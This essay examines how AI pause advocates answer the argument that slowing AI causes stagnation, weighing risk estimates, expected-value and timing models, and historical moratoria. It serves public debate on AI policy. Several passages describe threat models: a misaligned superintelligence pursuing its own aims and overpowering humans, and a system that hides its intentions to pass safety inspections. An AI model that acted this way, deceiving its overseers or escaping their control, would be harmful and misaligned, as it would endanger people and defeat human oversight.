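# How AI pause advocates answer the argument that slowing AI causes stagnation

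## The stagnation argument and the writers who reject it

An AI pause is a proposed halt to building more powerful general-purpose AI until developers meet stated safety conditions. Advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because they think it could kill everyone. Critics reply with the stagnation argument, which holds that slowing or halting advanced AI would itself be a grave harm or danger because of the progress forgone. The argument has three versions, which people often conflate, though someone can accept one and reject the others.

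### Delay costs lives

The bluntest statement comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls AI a "universal problem solver" and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If AI would have prevented a death, and someone prevented the AI, he counts that death as "a form of murder". His examples of what AI can fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. As premises:

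1. People are dying of causes that more capable AI would prevent.
2. Slowing AI pushes back the date at which AI starts preventing those deaths.
3. Whoever knowingly pushes back that date bears responsibility for the people who die in the meantime.

So slowing AI is a grave wrong, whatever the motive.

The word "murder" depends on premise 3, and most people do distinguish killing someone from getting in the way of a rescue. But a critic of pausing can drop the word and still object to the deaths, which are bad enough. A weaker premise is that the AI which cures people will not also kill them. Andreessen states this as a belief without arguing for it, writing that humans will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

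The researcher Katja Grace, who leans towards slowing AI, describes a more personal version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In this version, reaching a world of very long, good lives a bit late is fine for future generations, but people alive today might die just before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much more careful case based on the same worry in a 2026 paper.

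### Delay prolongs exposure to other dangers

AI is not the only existential risk, that is, the only risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are others. Nick Beckstead, then working on grant strategy at the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) that safe advanced AI could help with the rest. If it comes sooner, he wrote, "the world will spend less time at risk from these other factors". The argument runs:

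1. Each year humanity runs some risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI.
2. Advanced AI, if it arrives safely, would remove most of that risk.
3. A year of delay therefore adds a year of exposure.
4. A year of extra preparation reduces the risk from AI itself by less than the extra year of exposure adds.

So delay raises the total risk.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, and Beckstead tried to quantify it. He used a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points from advanced AI and the other 14 from everything else. Beckstead spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe AI would make the non-AI risks negligible. Getting AI a year earlier would then reduce extinction risk by about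 0.16 points. Rushing would cancel that gain if it raised the AI risk from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of roughly 3.3%.

More generally, if the risk from AI is r times all the other risks put together, speeding AI up by x years leaves total risk unchanged when it raises the AI risk by the fraction x/(85r). Beckstead's example assumes that 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. That is a reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the 0.16 points that each year of exposure to the other risks adds, so speeding up is safer. If the AI risk starts at 10% and the other assumptions stay the same, the research reduces it by 0.25 points a year, and waiting is safer. One reader, Brian Tomasik, commented that he put r at close to 10, and that with his estimate the model implied AI should not be sped up.

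Beckstead wrote that the conclusion was "highly sensitive" to parameters that are very hard to estimate, and that other estimates could reverse it. Grace quotes his finding in a footnote but cuts the sentence off before that caveat, which makes him sound surer than he was. Beckstead also doubted that the other risks are spread evenly over time. They seemed small to him in 2015 and would presumably peak later, as technology advanced. If so, the early years of a delay add less risk than the model implies.

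The blogger Scott Alexander gave a gloomier version of the argument in a 2023 essay summing up a debate about pausing AI. He takes the danger from AI seriously and is willing to consider some kinds of pause. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he also saw a better than even chance that, without AI, within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of death. By "Venezuela" he meant some mixture of economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and collapsing birth rates.

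Alexander is right not to conclude from the 50% and 20% figures that AI is the safer bet. The 50% covers both extinction and decline, over a century with no advanced AI at all. Spread at a constant rate, that comes to about 7% over ten years, and the first ten years should carry less because he expects the problems to take a few generations to reach crisis level. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds on AI a lot without adding much risk of collapse. Some readers thought even the 50% rested on weak evidence, since much of what he cited showed growth slowing, not civilization going backwards. The figure is a much stronger argument against never building advanced AI than against building it later.

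### A halt may never end

That leaves the fear that "later" turns into "never". Grace lists it among the objections she has met: is humanity supposed to do without powerful AI forever and "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun"? Others, she reports, seem to worry that AI research, once halted, "would never start again", and that humanity would never get to space. Spelled out:

1. Humanity needs advanced AI to achieve most of what it could achieve.
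2. A halt strong enough to work would create laws, agencies and taboos that are hard to undo.
3. So a halt that its supporters intend to last for years could last for good.

So a pause risks the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies of it.

Andreessen gives a reason to think such a loss would be destructive as well as sad. He names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argues that only technology can drive growth forever. He writes that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking, infighting and eventually collapse. His argument is about technology as a whole, so it applies to a halt in one technology only if premise 1 holds and the rest of science can't continue well enough without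 advanced AI.

### What the four sources ask for

Four sources set out much of the case on the other side, and they don't want the same thing.

Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group known for surveying AI researchers about where their field is going. She published her essay in December 2022, mainly for people who already worried about extinction from AI but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She "could go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea. Her tentative guess is yes, but her main point is that people should think about it. She uses "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing funding for AI in general, moving researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and halting certain kinds of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible. She accepts that such a halt might be permanent for some systems, if they turned out to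 be intrinsically unsafe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the other extreme. He is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has worked on making AI safe since 2001. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in TIME magazine in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wants an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his plan, governments would close the big clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improve. They would also be willing to bomb a rogue data center. He might exempt AI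 trained only on biology and biotechnology problems and never on internet text, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

An indefinite pause need not be permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that solving the safety problem could take 30 years or more, at least half the 60-odd years that AI took to reach its 2023 level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from his institute, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky still considers a halt urgent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, advises against merely keeping the option of a later shutdown open, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

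PauseAI is a volunteer movement, coordinated by a non-profit, that lobbies and protests for a pause. Most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, according to PauseAI's *FAQ*, so Andreessen's criticism fits them poorly. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty signed by every UN member state and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs. Nobody could train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed, and even safe systems of that kind would need strong democratic control. Under the proposal, a model exceeds the limit if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected to surpass GPT-4's abilities.

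PauseAI's proposal would keep narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) legal, including image recognition for diagnosing cancer. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) was calling for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", and its headline no longer mentioned GPT-4. But in the 2024 text, PauseAI concedes that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow anyone to train such systems. Critics who fear a permanent halt can fairly cite this concession.

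In 2024, Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, a long online case against racing to build superintelligence, for readers with no technical background. In the summary, they call on humanity to oppose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human can do on a computer, and the belief that whoever builds it first will gain extreme power. They want global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly". This wording suggests that they expect technology to keep developing under such governance and are not asking for an end to progress. The summary doesn't specify how long a stop should last or set a computing-power threshold.

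### Why they expect misaligned superintelligence to be fatal

All four are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Alignment is hard partly because of how companies make modern AI. Engineers feed a system huge amounts of data and let it change in response, rather than writing it line by line. *The Race to AGI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares this process to growing. Engineers can do it without understanding the result, so they can't simply look inside the system to check what it is aiming at.

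The argument for extinction begins with AI that can do everything a human can do on a computer. Such an AI could do AI research, and Leahy and colleagues expect it to improve quickly from that point to superintelligence and beyond. If its aims differed from ours, it would reshape the world for its own purposes, indifferent to what happens to people, much as humans have driven other species extinct without meaning them harm. People couldn't stop it, because it would be better than they are at planning, persuasion and everything else they might use against it. They also wouldn't get a second attempt. Yudkowsky stresses that engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure would kill the people who could have learned from it.

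Skeptics dispute the middle of this chain. They argue that today's language models mostly follow instructions and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to be ruthless has to show why it would be. The four sources also differ widely in how sure they are. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and says that about half of those researchers are more pessimistic than she is. PauseAI cites an average of 30% among AI safety researchers, with individual answers from 2% to 97%, and a mean of 14% among AI researchers generally, but warns that both groups are self-selected. Yudkowsky writes in TIME that if the work goes ahead, "everyone will die". The deaths that Andreessen points to still matter a great deal if the risk is 5 or 10%, but hardly at all if extinction is nearly certain, because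 the patients whom AI might have cured would die along with everyone else.

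## Weighing extinction risk against the cost of delay

How much the forgone benefits matter depends on how likely disaster is, and PauseAI starts with estimates of that risk. Its FAQ lists averages of 14% for AI researchers and 30% for safety researchers, and a median of only 5% for AI researchers. The self-selection PauseAI warns of may push the two averages in opposite directions, since people go into safety work because they fear bad outcomes, and into AI because they expect it to do good. PauseAI says that "right now, we're all boarding the AI plane", and compares this to a test flight on a new plane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash, which hardly anyone would board.

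### Where the risk figures come from

The 14% comes from a survey that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey worded its question about extinction in several ways and gave each wording to a different group. The question about the next 100 years went to 655 people, whose mean answer was 14.4% and whose median was 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up. Across the wordings, the mean ranged from 14% to 19.4%, according to PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*.

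The survey question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects people to survive under the rule of machines would therefore count towards the 14%, but the plane comparison treats both outcomes as a crash. The respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, so PauseAI can cite them as evidence of the danger but not as support for slowing AI.

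Some researchers object to the survey itself. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 people invited responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many took a "doomer" perspective, Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many of the people who didn't respond shared his view, the results overstate how worried the field is.

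The 30% figure is based on less evidence. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* acknowledges that it is the mean estimate of 44 safety researchers in 2021. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe from too little technical safety research at about 30% (median 20%), and the chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended at about 40% (median 30%).

Newer estimates of the risk vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on AI existential risk. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who got the original wording. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according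 to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which quotes the figure as of March 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. Unfamiliarity with the research may make experts less concerned, or those who are already worried may be more likely to read it.

Some people building AI are worried too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

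These numbers are all estimates, but the plane comparison doesn't depend on a precise figure, since people would also refuse to board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. The comparison's main weakness is that a passenger who refuses to board stays safe, whereas, according to the stagnation argument, humanity would not be safe if it slowed AI.

### An expected-value case for waiting

Liron Shapira (2024), in *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value*, tries to put the benefits of AI on the scale as well. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, posted his calculation on the forum LessWrong in answer to critics who tell PauseAI that it ignores what good AI could do. He compares expected values: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. His inputs are:

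- A future in which AI never gets beyond human intelligence is the baseline, worth $0.
- Superintelligence by 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, which he thinks is generous. If it comes in 2100, after decades of safety research, the chance is 70%.
- Success is worth $10^26, about the combined yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths.
- Failure costs $10^18, for a trillion future lives at a million dollars each.
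- Waiting the extra 66 years costs $10^24, for everyone who dies or suffers in the meantime. That is 1% of the value of success.

The sums are then:

- 2034: 0.5 × 10^26 − 0.5 × 10^18 ≈ 5.0 × 10^25
- 2100: 0.7 × (10^26 − 10^24) − 0.3 × 10^18 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

The future at stake is so large that a gain of 20 percentage points in safety far outweighs 66 years of ordinary human misery, so waiting is clearly the better choice. Shapira doubts that any "reasonable choice of numbers" would reverse this conclusion.

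He is too confident. The tests that follow use his inputs, but the arithmetic isn't in his post.

His case is strong on how little additional safety would justify waiting. Since delay reduces the value of success by 1%, waiting is better if it raises the chance of success from 50% to anything above 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5%. Even someone who expects 66 years of research to achieve very little should therefore wait.

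But the same numbers also argue strongly against giving up on superintelligence. Never building it is worth $0, while building it in 2034 is worth $5 × 10^25. Because the gain from success is 10^8 times larger than the loss from failure, building at once beats never building if the chance of success is better than about one in a hundred million. This is awkward for PauseAI, which concedes that the safety problem may be unsolvable. Shapira's calculation supports a temporary pause, but whether a pause would end is a separate dispute.

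A commenter pointed out that the $0 baseline leaves out the chance that civilization collapses from causes other than AI. Shapira replied that he expects the world to keep improving until 2100 and doubted that including this chance would matter. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks, and that a catastrophe before 2100 would eliminate the whole payoff. Waiting is then the better choice only if humanity has a better than 72% chance (0.5/0.693) of reaching 2100 intact, so the other risks must stay below about 0.5% a year.

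Most estimates are well below that. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with 10 percentage points from AI. The risk from everything else is therefore just under 7%, or about 0.07% a year. Waiting is the better choice at that rate, and also at Beckstead's 0.16 percentage points a year. Scott Alexander's even odds of death or decline within a century come to about 0.7% a year, which would favor not waiting, but only if a long decline destroyed as much value as extinction.

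So Shapira's conclusion survives if AI is as dangerous as he assumes. It is much less secure for people who think AI is safer, and he addresses his post to anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more. This is how far 66 years of waiting would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile:

| Risk if built in 2034 | Break-even risk in 2100, counting only Shapira's 1% cost | Break-even risk in 2100, adding Ord's other risks |
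|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 47% |
| 14% | 13% | 9% |
| 5% | 4% | None: waiting loses even at 0% |

In the bottom row, a 66-year delay loses about 4.5% of the expected prize at Ord's rate and another 1% from the delay itself. This total exceeds the 5% that perfect safety could save. The median answer among the AI researchers whom PauseAI cites is 5%, so a reasonable choice of numbers reverses the result for a delay until 2100. A shorter pause does better, since the benefit of a ten-year pause would offset its losses if it reduced a 5% risk to about 4.2%.

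### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In Shapira's calculation, the people who die during the delay make up at most 1% of the stakes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead works from a person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, matter morally. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills people now alive, and the loss of later generations adds nothing. In 2003, Bostrom started from the opposite premise, that future generations count, and showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. Shapira's calculation rests on the same idea.

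Bostrom compares the choice about building AI to heart surgery instead of a plane flight. A patient with severe heart disease can have a dangerous bypass operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or refuse and die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

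His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, people might go on dying at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

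(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for aging. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would give 1 − 40/60, about 33%.

Since hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, Bostrom goes on to ask when to launch. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after success (1/1,400), p0 the risk from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

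t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or today, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a 50% risk that safety work reduces by 5% of its remaining size each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. At that point the risk is still 32%. At the same rate of safety progress, anyone who starts with a risk below 32% should launch immediately. That covers the AI researchers' 14% and, narrowly, the safety researchers' 30%.

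Bostrom also finds that discounting future years generally lengthens the optimal delay, as does assuming that people value their thousandth year of life less than their fortieth. Assuming a much better quality of life after success shortens the delay, and so does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

The most important refinement for policy concerns when safety work is most productive. Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress until a system capable of general human-level work exists, rapid progress for weeks or months as researchers test that system, and good progress for perhaps another year before returns diminish. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly, for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his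 scenarios, it is best to reach the capability sooner than the world otherwise would.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists more than a dozen ways a badly run pause could backfire. He also says that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it, because most people now alive could then expect to see the launch. He later agreed with a commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to gain time, though he noted that it has been slow so far. PauseAI would leave narrow medical AI legal, so its members can accept much of Bostrom's reasoning and still argue for putting effort into it.

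### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the AI thinkers who have influenced him most, but Bostrom's paper appalled him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and, when challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the analysis that includes future generations may come too late to matter.

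That objection concerns Bostrom's priorities and doesn't challenge his mathematics. Häggström's point about preferences is more fundamental. The model adds up years of life weighted by their quality, but people want other things too, and he expects that most would laugh at an offer of a thousand years in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Polls give him some support. In a YouGov survey listed by PauseAI, 72% of Americans wanted AI to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. As far as the summary shows, though, the pollsters didn't ask respondents to consider a cure for aging.

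Häggström also wants informed consent, at least from a solid majority of the world's population, before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. His surgery analogy seems to me to fail here, because the patient decides about her own body, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody. A vote wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for the minority who are dying.

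A commenter raised another objection after Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The commenter inferred that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable in exchange for 1,400-year lives, then so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% those lives. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse, because killing 97% at least leaves survivors who could have descendants.

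Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that there may be moral reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. The first answer is fair but doesn't solve the problem, because under the more careful timing model, launching at a 32% risk is still optimal in the example above. The second relies on the distinction between killing and failing to save, which Andreessen has to ignore to call delay murder. It also gives Bostrom limited help, because people who launch a system they believe has a 32% chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing technology to progress.

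Other commenters said that living people care about more than their own lifespans, and also want their children to have good lives and humanity to survive. Bostrom does consider love for living relatives. He thinks the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and that these wishes roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to survive, which he said in the discussion was outside the paper's scope. He said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments act more as if they served present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally.

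That last claim is probably true, but the objection holds even if people give future generations far less weight than themselves. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's odds of surviving, the wait in the earlier example with a 50% starting risk would grow from about nine years to about 22, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. Bostrom's delays are short only if people care almost nothing about whether anyone comes after us.

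### The price of a year

If risk falls from 50% to 30% over 66 years, as Shapira assumes, Bostrom's timing formula gives today as the best launch date. Shapira and Bostrom can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer, and still disagree about what to do.

How much a year of delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile depends heavily on whether future generations count. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of living people die in each year of waiting, so starting from a 14% risk, another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 2 percentage points. If future generations count as they do for Shapira, and the other dangers are as small as Ord thinks, an average reduction of less than 0.1 points a year is enough, which is more than twenty times smaller. Only someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky can ignore this moral premise, because even in Bostrom's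 model, building AI isn't worthwhile if the risk is above 97% and research can't reduce it.

Nobody knows how much each year of delay would reduce the risk from AI. Shapira assumes about 0.3 percentage points and Beckstead uses 0.125 in an example, but both figures are guesses. On Bostrom's terms, both are far too low to justify waiting. If future generations count, they are high enough in most cases, though Beckstead's example favours hurrying because it uses a higher estimate of dangers other than AI.

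Bostrom hopes that studying a finished system before its release will speed up progress. This works only if the system stays contained during testing and its owners hold off on releasing it when the tests go badly. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to leave no chance for a second attempt. If that failure can happen in the laboratory, a pause that starts after the system is built comes too late.

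## Whether a pause would end technological progress

Shapira's expected-value calculation favors a long wait for superintelligence but not an endless one, so anyone who relies on it has to believe the wait would end. Most pause advocates do. They also think people could get most of what they want from AI in the meantime, and that rejecting one technology doesn't make someone anti-technology.

### Whether the halt would be temporary

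Grace devotes two sentences to the fear of a permanent halt, under the heading "Delay is probably finite by default". She says the idea sounds wild to her and, to her credit, admits, "I think I'm missing too much of the reasoning to usefully counterargue". But she gives no argument for the claim in the heading.

A footnote elsewhere in her essay provides the basis for one. There she quotes Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, halting only AI would just delay it, since progress in the rest of science would keep making AI easier to build.

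In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Aguirre is a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He concedes that the caps will get harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better training methods may make them less relevant or force governments to tighten them.

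A permanent halt would be hard to sustain as computers get cheaper, but governments could respond by imposing stricter controls. Critics of an indefinite pause expect this, arguing that states would eventually have to monitor private computers and suppress research on better training methods worldwide to stop people from training dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. Such a regime could do lasting harm even if the ban later lapsed.

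Grace writes about delay mostly in response to the opposite worry, that it would be too short to matter. She accepts that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but thinks even that is plausibly worthwhile. Safety research would continue, and each year of delay would give the world eight billion more person-years, only a tiny fraction of which would have to go to something useful. Geopolitics changes often, so governments that can't cooperate now may be able to later. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020, when covid was spreading. A single year might be long enough for people to come to support a longer delay.

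That last reason is in tension with the claim that delay is finite. If one year of delay persuades the public to allow another, a temporary halt can become a long one, yet Grace counts that persuasion as a benefit. She also says that slowdowns caused by regulation or public distaste often last much longer than a year or two.

Past halts have gone both ways:

| Restraint | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
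| Scientists' moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from different organisms | 1974 | Ended in 1975, with safety guidelines in its place |
| US bar on human trials of strep A vaccines | 1970s | Ended in the 2000s |
| Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident | 2011 | Turned into a complete phase-out |
| US funding pause for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous | 2014 | Ended in 2017, with a review process in its place |
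| Bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit | Various | Still in force in many countries |

During the DNA moratorium, scientists had to settle the fairly narrow question of which precautions would contain the organisms, and they went back to the laboratory once they had a workable answer. Objections to cloning are partly moral, and no experiment can settle those. The German case is the most worrying for pause advocates, because a halt meant to last three months became part of a larger campaign that already had its own supporters. An AI pause could similarly attract people who mainly want to protect their jobs, and they would have no reason to end it when the safety problem was solved.

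To show that restraint isn't radical, Grace gives her own list of technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The list supports her point. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have often settled on similar levels of caution. In the case of human genetic modification, they did so without any explicit agreement that she knows of.

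The same list is much weaker evidence that restraint is short or does little harm. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, or about 15 million over 30 years. Most of those deaths may have had nothing to do with the ban, since nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine that worked, or how soon. But if earlier trials would have prevented even 1% of them, the ban led to 150,000 deaths. Anyone who cites the ban as a precedent for pausing AI also has to accept it as evidence that a pause could do serious harm.

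Grace uses the example of penicillin to argue that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, which makes a pause look more feasible. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example also weakens the case that a pause would end by itself. If such a valuable discovery could go undeveloped for 11 years with no law against it, profit alone may not restart a field that governments have shut down and whose researchers have moved on.

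Whether a pause would end progress therefore depends largely on what has to happen before work resumes. PauseAI wants AI to be "provably safe" first. Critics doubt that anyone could meet that condition within decades, because a system that hides its intentions might pass every inspection. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof that an AI system has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down. In 2025 he thought such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to extend them to longer programs and more complex properties.

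The longest list of conditions comes from Elmore and De Simone, the executive director and the organizing director of PauseAI US. They consider solving alignment necessary but not sufficient. Other conditions that "might need to be met" include trustworthy guardrails in national and global institutions, plans for mass unemployment, and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum. They also want a cultural shift toward thinking more deeply about the future and extending moral concern to later generations, though it's hard to see how anyone could tell that this last condition had been met. They want humanity to compare the likely results of superintelligence with "the alternative of an indefinite pause", so they treat a lasting halt as an option.

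Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *The Compendium*, has a more definite plan for ending a pause. His group's policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases called Safety, Stability and Flourishing, and the last includes "transformative AI under human control", according to London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*. But a pause can last longer than intended, as the German government's planned three-month pause did.

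Grace's "by default" is therefore too strong. A halt has a fair chance of ending if it is run by people who want the technology back and a narrow technical test decides when it ends, but a halt that must wait for a wiser civilization could last as long as people disagree about what wisdom is.

### How much people could have without superintelligence

A long pause would matter less if other kinds of AI could supply most of the benefits. Grace isn't sure that people alive today face a real choice between slower AI and longer lives. She wrote in 2022 that existing techniques, at their existing scale, could plausibly help a lot with medicine and longevity. If developers shifted from general-purpose agents to medical systems, research on aging might even go faster. She notes that others disagree.

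PauseAI says in its FAQ that almost all existing AI would stay legal, along with most future models, and that the ban would cover only "the largest general-purpose AI systems". Whether that is true depends on where governments set the limit and when. PauseAI's 2024 proposal set it at GPT-4. Every leading general-purpose model of 2026 is far beyond that, so a government that adopted that limit today would have to either withdraw products that people already use or exempt them.

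Aguirre draws the line by what a system can do as well as by computing power. He describes AI by three properties:

- autonomy, or how independently it acts
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle
- intelligence, or how well it performs them

The danger lies in combining high levels of autonomy, generality and capability, which is how he defines AGI. He calls AI systems without that combination "Tool AI". A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but does only one thing. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them with major efforts to control them. These could include a very capable general "oracle", which answers questions but doesn't act on its own.

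Aguirre thinks that with tools like these, people "may lose surprisingly little" by waiting to build AGI. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the models available at the time of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one. Aguirre acknowledges that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He accepts it because people can still build AGI after waiting, but may not get another chance if they rush. This argument works for humanity as a whole, but not for a patient who dies during the wait, and Bostrom's analysis starts from that patient's position.

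The strongest reply to pause advocates is that the AI agents they fear are also the ones that could do the most for progress. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends faster AI development on the grounds that it would help billions of people now alive. When a commenter suggested speeding up systems like AlphaFold while slowing down language models, the author disagreed, expecting AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can stand in for workers in many jobs. Medical advances depend on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the machines require other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research alone would not have created. On this view, better medical AI won't cure cancer or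 reverse aging by itself, but agents that could build up all the supporting industries might.

Aguirre partly concedes the point. He writes in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the properties he describes tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that cannot easily be made autonomous.

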